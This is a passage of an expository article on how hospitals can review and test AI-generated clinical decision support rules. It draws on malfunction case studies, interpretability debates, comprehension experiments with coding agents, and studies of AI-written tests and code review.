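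Someone, apparently by accident, had added conditions for the child's gender and smoking status to the rule and left both values blank. In this system a blank condition always came out false, so the rule never fired. A reviewer might have found it odd that a rule for toddlers checked smoking status, but a blank condition could reasonably mean that any value is acceptable. To find the fault, they would have had to run the rule or know how the software interpreted it. Wright and colleagues estimate that the hospital missed 176,708 alerts over 850 days. The number of children affected was much lower, because the same alert could appear several times during one visit.

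Developers normally keep generated code in a version-control system that records every edit, which makes it easier to find the right version. But a rule also depends on drug lists and settings, which are often stored elsewhere in the record system.

### From one patient to all of them

A reviewer who can trace one patient through the code could in principle trace every possible patient, but the number of cases grows quickly with the number of conditions. A rule with 12 yes-or-no conditions has 4,096 (2^12) combinations of answers. At ten seconds each, tracing them would take more than eleven hours. Two such rules with separate conditions have about 16.8 million (4,096 × 4,096) combinations, which would take more than five years of continuous work. If each condition can also be unknown, as when a new patient's potassium level hasn't been measured yet, a single rule has 531,441 (3^12) combinations.

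These figures overstate the work, and reading the code shows by how much. If a rule fires only when all 12 conditions hold, 13 patients are enough to check the logic: one who meets every condition and 12 who each fail a different one. A reviewer can also check two unrelated rules separately, which leaves 8,192 combinations instead of 16.8 million. The larger number matters when the rules affect each other, for instance when one suggests potassium and the other suggests a blood-pressure drug that makes the body retain potassium. Readable code therefore makes prediction easier, but it cannot show how the hospital's data will change after the review.

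The best-documented example is an alert at Brigham and Women's whose rule had only a few conditions. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, often disturbs the thyroid, so the alert suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. The rule identified the drug by its internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

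At first this made no difference. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them, and new patients would not have qualified for a year. After that the number of alerts slowly declined, as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started it under the new one. One of the researchers discovered the problem by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear for several test patients during a demonstration. Staff corrected the rule the next day. Wright and colleagues estimate that the alert should have fired 33,293 times during the malfunction, but it fired 23,519 times, so about 29 percent of the alerts were missing.

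A reviewer who read the rule in 2011 would have found nothing wrong with its logic. If they had then traced a patient who had been on amiodarone since 2008, the alert would have appeared correctly. Only tracing a patient who had started the drug after the change could have exposed the fault, and a reviewer who didn't know about the change had no reason to choose such a patient.

In two other cases at the hospital, the faults were outside the rules. In one, programmers tidied up the code that processed all reminders, intending no change in behaviour, and the system produced about 1.24 million alerts when the researchers would have expected 381,000. It recommended a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the other, a separate service that classified drugs began reporting that no drug belonged to the antiplatelet classes, which include aspirin. An alert then recommended such drugs for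 patients already taking them.

To see whether other hospitals had similar problems, the team surveyed chief medical information officers, who are usually doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 18 named changes to codes or data fields as a cause. None was totally confident that their hospital would catch every malfunction before it reached users. The invitation went to a professional mailing list, and people who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to reply. The survey therefore shows that the problem extends beyond Boston, but not how common it is.

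The larger collection of 68 malfunctions gives a better idea of where the faults lie:

| Cause of the malfunction | Cases |
|---|---|
| An analyst built a sound design incorrectly | 14 |
| The design itself was wrong | 11 |
| A new code or term appeared and nobody updated the rule | 10 |
| The record software had a defect | 10 |
| Something went wrong in moving rules between computer systems, such as from test to live | 7 |
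| The values or units of the data changed | 6 |
| An outside service failed | 4 |
| The alert's text did not match its logic | 3 |
| Someone wrongly switched a rule on or off | 2 |
| Someone changed a component that another rule also used | 1 |

In 28 cases, the fault was in the rule's design, construction or wording, where a careful reader with clinical knowledge had a chance of finding it. In the other 40, the cause lay at least partly outside the rule a reviewer would have read. This division is rough, and it doesn't measure how often reading works, because Wright and colleagues generally left out faults that hospitals corrected before release. The collection also depended on what people remembered or chose to report. Still, 31 of the 68 rules worked properly at first, so no review before release could have found a fault in them.

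Drug lists are a frequent source of such trouble. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that suggested treatment to smokers not yet taking a drug to help them quit. The rule's list of such drugs included varenicline, then available only as a tablet. In 2021 the FDA approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The record system automatically added the spray to the list, and smokers who used it stopped triggering the alert. One of the researchers discovered this after seeing an advertisement for the spray on Facebook. Making every rule consider how a patient takes a drug would not always help. Another organisation's alert for duplicate blood thinners did this, so it failed to appear when doctors prescribed an injection to patients already taking tablets.

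Even people with full access to a rule and its history sometimes cannot explain what it did. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of data on 226 rules at Oregon Health & Science University. They found unusual patterns in 21 and confirmed four as malfunctions, none of which staff or users had noticed before. Of the other 17, eight had innocent explanations and nine remained unexplained.

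One of the four was an alert for patients with coronary artery disease who had no prescription for an antiplatelet drug. In October 2010 someone lengthened the list of drugs that suppress the alert. The number of alerts began to rise that day and at least doubled, from about 200 a month, although anyone reading the edit would have expected it to fall. The pharmacy specialists involved could not explain the increase, or why the number later fell to just below its old level.

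### Correct logic and good care

A rule that does exactly what its designers intended may still not be good for patients. Even if the potassium rule worked as intended, it would make its suggestion for a patient whose doctor had ordered potassium five minutes earlier, and for one who was dying and no longer wanted treatment. Whether the rule does more good than harm depends on how often it makes such suggestions and how clinicians respond to them.

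Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues reviewed about 1,500 alerts that interrupt clinicians at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group (*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, 2025). One warned that a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions. In April 2023, staff overrides of this alert rose sharply, mostly at one site. Technical staff examined the alert and found no errors in its logic and no changes to the live system.

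Interviews suggested other explanations. Around that time, the Mayo Clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. The alert had first served infection-control administrators, but a later change made it interrupt nurses too, and nurses at the site felt that this kind of surveillance was not their job. Many were also new to the role. The researchers recommended showing the alert only to the administrators. The overrides show that the alert was not working as a warning to nurses, but the researchers don't report whether any patient went without proper isolation, so we can't tell whether it led to harm.

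Another alert was meant to prompt nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It appeared roughly 141,000 times in six months, and nurses took no action 98 percent of the time. The clinic's experts attributed this to the alert's reliance on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list, even if the patient had come to hospital for something else. Someone reading the code could easily have approved that rule.

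### Readable training code, unreadable weights

The rules discussed so far can be read in the code, but much of what determines a learned model's output cannot. The training code specifies the model's structure and how to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The values of those weights come from the data. Running the same code on the records of two hospitals will produce two models that may give different outputs for the same patient. A reviewer can open the file of weights, but a clinician cannot tell from millions of numbers which features of an X-ray matter to the output. A model can learn to rely on chest drains, as the one in Aachen did, even if its training code never mentions them.

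A readable line in a generated rule can also conceal such a model. The condition `if risk_score(patient) > 0.7` is as clear as the potassium rule, but reading it gives the reviewer almost no idea which patients will meet it.

Some learned models are small enough to read. The San Francisco team caught the leaked diagnoses in its head-injury model by reading it, but no one could have told from the model's questions that it worked badly at one of the two campuses.

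### Interpretable models or explanations

Researchers disagree about what to do when a model is too complex to read. The main positions date from 2018 to 2021, before clinicians began to use coding agents. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wrote that a black box can be either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that a company keeps secret. Access to the code and weights solves only the problem of secrecy.

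Developers often add an explanation to a complex model, such as a list of the factors that contributed most to a result or a map that highlights part of an image. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects that these explanations cannot be completely faithful, because one that reproduced everything the model computes could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Even when it gives the same result as the model, it may use factors that the model does not. An image map also shows only which part of the image the model used, not how the model used it. In one of Rudin's examples, the map for why a picture might show a husky looks essentially the same as the map for why it might show a flute.

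Rudin therefore recommends models simple enough to understand without a separate explanation. Contrary to the usual objection, Rudin argues, these models are often as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful fields such as age or a laboratory value. For example, COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes is about as accurate. Complexity also makes data-entry errors more likely. If people mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where complex models have brought large gains in accuracy.

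Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubted that current explanations could make decisions about individual patients transparent or give clinicians good reason to trust them. Clinicians often cannot tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. For example, an explanation that highlights a kidney does not prove that the model recognised a kidney. But Ghassemi and colleagues saw some use for explanations. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, based on a talk by Ghassemi, explanations can and should help people audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases.

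HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarised the argument of Babic and colleagues, who called what users gain from such explanations "ersatz understanding". They also wrote that the black box remains the basis for decisions because it is typically more accurate. Their main disagreement with Rudin is about this difference in accuracy. Hospitals have little reason to accept a black box for decisions that a simple model could support if simple models are usually as accurate, but insisting on a simple model could harm patients if they are not.

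In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, a more recent defence of explanations, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem with the kidney applies mainly to images, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own, whereas a field in a health record does. If an explanation names a patient's glucose and body mass index as the main reasons for a high risk score, a clinician can judge whether that is plausible. They also argue that hospitals need not choose between explaining a model and testing it in a clinical trial, since explanations can expose an implausible model before anyone spends money on the trial. Like Rudin, they prefer simple models wherever possible.

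The point about record fields is good, but a list of important fields doesn't show how the model combined them. Clinicians may also be quicker to believe an explanation that confirms what they already thought. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend training. Their article offers arguments rather than an experiment, so it doesn't establish whether clinicians who see such explanations catch more of a model's mistakes.

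### Does transparency help people notice mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a related question in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, through four experiments with 3,800 lay participants. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model that added up amounts for features such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others. Everyone saw the same prediction for each apartment, except for one unusual apartment.

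In the first experiment, participants who saw the formula of a two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its good predictions more closely than people who used an eight-feature model without seeing its formula. The model's predictions for the last two apartments were much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, even when a one-bedroom apartment had three. Participants who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than those who did not, though for the apartment with two bathrooms, the difference in how far they moved from the prediction was too small to be sure of. The second experiment repeated the first with prices closer to the national average, and the results were very similar.

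Only the short formula made people better at predicting the model's output, and those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at it. People who saw either formula were also worse at correcting the model's nonsensical prediction for the odd apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted participants from what was unusual about the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

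It is uncertain how far this applies to hospitals. The participants were online workers who earned a few dollars and judged one apartment after another. A pharmacist, by contrast, may have an hour to examine a single rule and knows far more about the subject. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about expert reviewers and no reason to hide code from them. They do suggest a simple precaution, which is to write down what should happen to a few unusual patients before opening the code.

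### AI models as readers

A hospital could also ask a second coding agent to read what the first one wrote. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel found limits to this too in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (October 2026). They gave six agents programming tasks of increasing size. The agents were nearly perfect at most of them, even when the programs were long, because they could use tools to search and run the code.

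A harder task required the agents to compare two blocks of code that did almost the same thing. The researchers had renamed variables, reordered lines and split some calculations into several steps without changing the result. They had also altered a few lines in ways that did change it. The agents had to merge everything the blocks had in common and keep only the real differences separate. Their accuracy fell as the blocks grew from 5 to 200 lines. The merged code still behaved correctly in more than 90 percent of cases, so most failures came from not identifying exactly which lines differed.

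A reviewer faces a similar task when an agent rewrites a whole rule to make one small change. A standard comparison of the old and new files marks nearly every line as different, and the reviewer has to work out which differences affect patients.

The test used artificial arithmetic and models that newer ones have since overtaken, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the type of mistake may be more informative than the exact scores. Accuracy improved most when the researchers left the variable names unchanged, which suggests that the agents relied on names to infer what the code did. An agent that reads the potassium rule this way might trust the name `on_dialysis` without checking which dialysis codes it covers.

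## How well people understand code they did not write

An AI reviewer can miss faults, so a hospital will usually want a person to check the code too, and that person probably did not write it. When an analyst built a rule by hand, colleagues could assume that at least one person had once understood it. Generated code has no such author, and the closest equivalent is the person who instructed the agent and accepted the result. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much that person understands.

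### Students, an agent and a web game

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computing students from two American colleges 50 minutes to build a small browser game. The game was a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, in which each player places two symbols per turn and a full row or column wins. The students averaged about five years of programming experience.

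The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two AI assistants, both based on GPT-4.1. Twenty-seven students used an agent. They described what they wanted, and it edited their files, showed them each edit to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other students used a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only general help and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. The researchers told neither group that questions about the code would follow.

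Each student then answered 12 questions about their own program, seeing only the snippets in the questions. After that, everyone had 20 minutes to add three features (another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button) with only the chatbot to help.

Agent users finished the first version faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on the questions. The effect size was above 0.80, which means that the two groups' averages were more than 0.8 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user understood their program better than nearly four in five agent users did. The gap depended heavily on the type of question:

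| Question about the student's own code | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would the website do if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give the right snippet half the time, so agent users barely recognised their own programs. But they predicted the effect of a change as well as chatbot users did, and of these tasks that is the closest to behavioural understanding. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. The questions can't have been trivial, since both groups got about a quarter wrong.

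The two groups did about equally well at adding features, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. According to the researchers' analysis, the agent left its users with a better program to extend but a poorer understanding of it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the quiz scores, because the researchers randomly assigned the assistants but not how well the students understood the program.

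Students who knew more about web programming beforehand understood their code better, whether they used the chatbot or the agent. In the chatbot group they also built better programs, but in the agent group nearly everyone built a good one, so a program's quality no longer indicated how much its maker knew. A hospital should therefore not infer much about a clinician's ability to check a prototype from how polished it is.

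### From a web game to a ward

Some features of the experiment make the problem look larger than it would be in a hospital. The questions relied heavily on memory and asked students to recognise their own snippets. A pharmacist reviewing a metformin warning has the code open and doesn't need to recognise it to approve it. The students also had no particular reason to study what the agent wrote, since they took part for course credit and no one would be harmed if the game broke.

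Other features of the study make the problem look smaller. The students could all read code, which many clinicians cannot do. A student could play the game and see whether the turns alternated, but a clinician who tests the potassium rule on a few ordinary patients will not see how it affects someone on peritoneal dialysis. The equal scores on predicting changes may therefore not hold for clinical rules. The students also worked from a complete list of requirements, whereas guidelines leave gaps that the agent has to fill.

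Most importantly, the researchers did not plant faults and count how many the students found, so an effect size of 0.80 on a quiz cannot be converted into a number of missed errors. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that directing an agent and accepting its edits does not by itself give a person the understanding they would have gained from writing the code. I expect this to hold for clinicians too, because it does not depend on the game.

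How the agent users worked also seems to matter. The seven who accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78 percent on the questions, compared with 62 percent for the six who let edits through by typing their next request. The groups were small, and the careful reviewers knew more to begin with, though the pattern held when the researchers allowed for prior knowledge. Even the careful reviewers scored below the average chatbot user. Students also understood programs better when they were shorter and had fewer comments, so a hospital that tells its agent to explain every line in a comment may not be helping its reviewers.

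### Learning while an AI does the work

Most programmers have learned to review code by writing and repairing it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less from a programming task when AI helps. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

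The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, an effect size of 0.74, and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask why code fails, and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. If so, people who code with AI help get less practice at debugging, a skill that reviewers of faulty code need.

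Within the AI group, four people who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about the code averaged 86 percent. Participants chose how to work, so the more capable ones may have asked more questions. In the web-game experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored no better than those who pasted in the requirements. Asking for an explanation may help only if the person then uses it.

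The quiz came immediately after the task, and Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did this work, cautions that the quiz may not predict longer-term skill. Other trials have found effects in both directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them, including one by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised 211 participants' later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, and most of it remained a week later. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. AI help therefore doesn't have to erode skill, but the risk is greatest where people hand over the whole task, which is how a busy hospital would be most tempted to use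 a coding agent.

### Twice the output, no more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the expectation that software will get worse if people understand generated code less well. The study followed 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can examine before it joins the main program.

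The company reached the target. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 percent of them as AI-written. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a comment written by a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

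Yet the share of reverts, changes that undo an earlier change, did not rise. Within two weeks of an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results count against the view that generated code soon breaks unless a human reads it closely. Perhaps automated tests and AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or human reviews had never caught many serious faults.

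But developers can revert a change only after someone notices that it is wrong. At a software company, customers complain when a feature stops working. When the amiodarone alert in Boston stopped appearing for some patients, nobody noticed for more than three years, and a count of reverts would have shown no problem during that time. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss many defects and incidents, and that they cannot rule out a cost in quality. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. Without records of the underlying problems, they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

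By the same estimate, each developer produced 1.4 times as many reverts as before, even though the share of changes reverted stayed steady. Patients are exposed to more risk when a hospital's system contains more faulty rules, even if the hospital has also added many good ones.

In a survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026), developers said that when they worked with AI, they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do and reviewed fewer pull requests. They reported practically no change in how often they found and fixed bugs.

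### What reviewers do with AI-written code

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations about specific blocks of code in 300 open-source projects. Conversations that a human reviewer started had 11.8 percent more rounds when the code was AI-written than when it was human-written. The increase is small, on an average of 1.76 rounds, and doesn't necessarily reflect closer scrutiny, because an agent that wrote the code often replies. In one exchange of 16 turns, an agent offered to submit some changes separately and then said it could not.

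Requests for clarification also made up a smaller share of reviewers' comments on AI-written code (17 percent) than on human-written code (31 percent). The reasons are unclear. Some generated code may need less explanation, or reviewers may doubt that the agent can give a useful answer. A similar drop in reviews of clinical rules would matter, because a question such as "why does this accept a kidney result from last year?" can uncover a decision that no clinician made.

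Zhong and colleagues also found that developers adopted 16.6 percent of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5 percent of human reviewers' suggestions. These were suggestions for improving code under review, so the rates do not show how often teams accept code that AI has written. AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and humans made 25,673, so developers adopted about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from humans. They rejected or ignored some 73,000 of the AI suggestions. The adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than adopted human suggestions did, which may make it harder for the next person to understand.

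### Automation bias and "comprehension abdication"

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to miss what it does not flag. For example, a reviewer might approve the potassium rule because the agent's summary lists dialysis patients as excluded, without opening the code that identifies them. *The VIBE-HI framework* (Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that simple training does little to remove it. The data do not show whether the silent approvals at the software company are an example of this bias or reflect a reasonable decision to spend little time on harmless changes.

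Alqheedan and Alzughaibi argue that clinicians who vibe code also risk "comprehension abdication", which means leaving understanding to the AI system so completely that they cannot explain the software, anticipate how it will fail or reliably change it. They distinguish this from "comprehension debt", in which the work of understanding generated code is put off but can still be done.

We can test whether the new term adds anything by looking for cases where only one of the two problems occurs. An analyst who trusts the agent's summary of the potassium rule, despite being able to read and understand the rule itself, shows only automation bias. A nurse who distrusts a home-made dose calculator and checks it against 200 worked examples shows little automation bias, but still cannot explain the code. Reminding the analyst to be careful might help, but the nurse needs a colleague who can read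 the program.

The term "vibe coding" also draws attention to a real change in who understands the software. A hospital that buys a closed product may not understand its code, but traditionally an engineer at the vendor did. If the product was vibe-coded, it is possible that no one has read the code.

The concept, though, combines abilities that do not always occur together. In the web-game experiment, people who used an agent were worse at saying what their code was for but no worse at predicting the effect of a change. The terms "inspectability" and "behavioural understanding" distinguish these abilities. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi also write that developers who give up this knowledge no longer hold responsibility for what the code does. Taken literally, that would excuse people who release code without reading it. Their framework avoids this by requiring a named owner for every tool.

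No one has yet tested the concept empirically. When Alqheedan and Alzughaibi wrote, they knew of no documented patient-safety incident traced to a vibe-coded clinical tool. They attributed this to how new the practice is, but poor tracing or a low rate of harm could also explain it.

### How much do extra reviewers help?

A hospital that doubts one reviewer is enough can add more. Suppose each reviewer catches 60 percent of faults, independently of the others. One reviewer then misses 40 percent, and three together miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent.

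Now suppose that a fifth of the faults are invisible to every reviewer, and that each reviewer catches 75 percent of the rest. Each reviewer alone still catches 60 percent of all faults (0.75 × 0.8), so testing reviewers individually could not distinguish this case from the previous one. But three reviewers together now miss about 21 percent of all faults, which is the invisible fifth plus 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 of the rest.

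| Number of reviewers | Faults missed if misses are unrelated | Faults missed if a fifth are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 5 | 1% | 20% |

These percentages are invented, because none of the research described here measured how many faults people catch in clinical rules. Whatever the real percentages are, adding more reviewers with similar blind spots will not catch the faults they all overlook.

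Reviewers who work separately can still miss the same fault. Three pharmacists could each approve the potassium rule because none of them knows that the dialysis unit records peritoneal dialysis under its own code. The three clinicians who graded the NICE rules worked independently, but they all judged from the same material. AI reviewers may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code.

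Adding someone who knows different things therefore helps more. Suppose the hospital replaces the third pharmacist with a dialysis nurse who catches 60 percent of the faults that are invisible to pharmacists and none of the others. The team now misses 40 percent of those faults, which make up a fifth of the total, and about 6 percent of the rest, or 13 percent overall. The nurse alone finds only 12 percent of all faults, fewer than the third pharmacist, but the team misses far fewer faults with the nurse than it did with the pharmacist.

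### Conditions for a meaningful review

Time is the condition with the clearest field evidence. As the software company's output grew, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have a fixed amount of careful attention. A hospital that doubles its rule changes should not expect its pharmacists to review twice as many properly, and may have to limit the number of changes or hire more reviewers. How long a clinician needs to review one rule is still unknown.

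Competence matters too, since students' prior knowledge predicted their understanding whether or not they used the agent. A reviewer of clinical software needs to know programming, medicine and how the local hospital records its data, and few people know all three. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi would let clinicians specify software that informs treatment but have engineers write and validate the code. The engineers would supply the programming knowledge, but someone who knows how the wards work would still have to check their assumptions.

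Reviewers also have to do more than read and approve. They can write down the results they expect before opening the code, as the apartment-price experiments suggested. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) went further and planted small bugs in correct AI-written code. The 917 students in their introductory programming course knew that the AI was likely to make mistakes, and they could see which test had failed. They often repaired planted bugs by editing the code directly, and their next attempt succeeded more often than when the fault came from their own unclear instructions. Many said they had become more careful about checking. Because a failed test always alerted the students to the fault, the results do not show whether they would have spotted it unaided.

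Hospitals could also use planted faults to measure how well their reviewers find errors. A safety team could add known faults to a sample of rules in a test system, count how many the reviewers found, and replace the invented 60 percent with the measured figure. It could also see which faults everyone missed.

Another option is to test whether the people responsible for the code can explain it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors ask developers at AI companies to explain selected pieces of their work without AI help. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it. Auditors could check a random sample. If teams could not explain one piece of work in ten, 22 audits would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least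 one such piece. The proposal is untested, but they cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. In a hospital, an auditor might ask the person who signed off the potassium rule what it does for a patient with no recent result.

Reviewers must also be able to reject a change. None of these researchers compared reviewers who could block a release with reviewers who could only comment, so the case for this rests more on logic than on data. But a pharmacist who understands a fault in a rule cannot protect patients from it without the power to stop the rule from going live. If a hospital's reviewers have not sent back any changes in a year, the code may have been very good, or the reviewers may have felt unable to object. Planting a few serious faults in the code they review would help to show which.

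## Testing software when reading it is not enough

Reviewers can also run the software and compare its output with what should have happened. Each test case pairs an input with an expected result. For example, if a patient with an eGFR of 28 has a new order for metformin, the rule should block the order. Pharmacists and nurses can write such cases and judge the results without reading code. How much they can learn from a passed test depends on where the expected result came from and whether the test could have failed.

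### Writing the tests before the code

Some programmers write the tests first and then work on the code until the tests pass. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes the use of this method for an alert at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas. People who have had a stroke may not be able to swallow safely, so emergency nurses check this before giving them drugs by mouth. The alert had to appear when a nurse scanned an oral drug for a patient with a suspected stroke and no recorded swallowing check.

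The team described the intended behaviour in spreadsheets that clinicians could review, and a program compared each entry with the alert's settings in the record system. Every test failed at first because the alert did not exist yet. After the first build, one test still failed because the alert was set to stay off for 2 hours, instead of 24, after a nurse confirmed that a patient could take drugs by mouth.

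The tests could not find a mistake in the specification. The rule looked for scheduled orders of oral drugs, but the emergency department often ordered drugs "as needed", so the alert missed some patients. The team discovered this only when they ran the alert on live patients without showing it to the nurses. They then corrected the tests and the rule. Users reported no faults after the alert went live. This is better evidence against unwanted alerts than against missing ones, because nurses can't report an alert that never appeared. The project covered one fairly simple alert and did not measure whether the method prevents more faults than usual practice.

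Tests written from a guideline are good at catching translation errors, such as "over 60" for "60 and over". The person writing them also has to settle questions the guideline leaves open, which the coding agent would otherwise settle without anyone noticing. For example, to write the expected result for a patient whose last kidney test is a year old, they have to decide how old a result can be and still be used.

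### When the same model writes the code and the tests

A coding agent can write the tests too, but it matters a good deal whether it writes them before or after the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that AI models had written for standard programming exercises and had five models write tests for them. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code exposed about 14 percent of the faults, while tests written from the task description alone exposed 25 percent.

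Showing a model both the code and the description was hardly better than showing it the code alone, and asking it to reason step by step did not help. In both of the main set-ups, the tests ran at least 95 percent of the program's lines on average. A hospital committee should not take such a coverage figure as a sign that the tests would find a fault. The detection rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose the hardest fault to detect for each exercise and used mostly smaller, cheaper models.

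Models that write tests from code seem to take whatever the code does as the intended behaviour. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, tested this on 318 functions from real projects, each with a faulty and a corrected version. When models saw the faulty version instead of the corrected one, the share of tests that counted the faulty behaviour as correct rose from 0.46 to 3.84 percent, and the share that would have exposed the fault fell from 8.51 to 2.98 percent. Models that wrote more useful tests from correct code were also misled more often by faulty code, so a more capable model may not solve the problem.

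When the model first described what each function was supposed to do, then wrote tests from the description with the code removed, at least one test exposed the fault in an average of 73 functions, up from 45. With the code left in beside the description, the number was only 52. Hospitals have an advantage because a guideline already describes the intended behaviour, so nobody has to reconstruct it from code that may be wrong.

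*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) concludes that Claude's tests are no weaker than those written by people. But even a model that is given only the guideline can misread an ambiguous sentence both when it writes the code and when it writes the tests.

### Do coding agents catch their own bugs?

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 212 changes to open-source software that had passed review but contained a defect, which developers repaired a median of 88 days later. In one case, a testing tool began to recognise a certain kind of software installation by a marker file, and nobody had considered that one popular system doesn't create that file. The researchers gave 11 AI models the original task for each change and checked whether their solutions also avoided the defect.

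The models completed 60.7 percent of the tasks on average, but only 14.8 percent without the defect. The best, Claude Opus 5, reached 24.5 percent. When the researchers described the defect to five of the models, those models repaired it in 91.2 percent of cases, so the difficulty was almost entirely in noticing it. The models did worse on defects that gave a wrong answer without raising an error than on those that raised one, which is worrying for clinical rules.

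Asking an agent to review its finished work had mixed results. After reviewing its work, Claude Opus 5 completed 35.9 percent of tasks without the defect, but the share of original tasks it completed at all fell from 77.8 to 68.4 percent because some of its corrections broke things that had worked. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same pattern, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained little.

These results suggest that a hospital gets more from an agent by giving it a specific, awkward patient case than by asking whether it has finished checking. They do not show that agents are worse than people. Human developers introduced every one of these defects and human reviewers missed them, so humans would score zero on this test by construction. Newer models may also do better.

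### Choosing awkward cases

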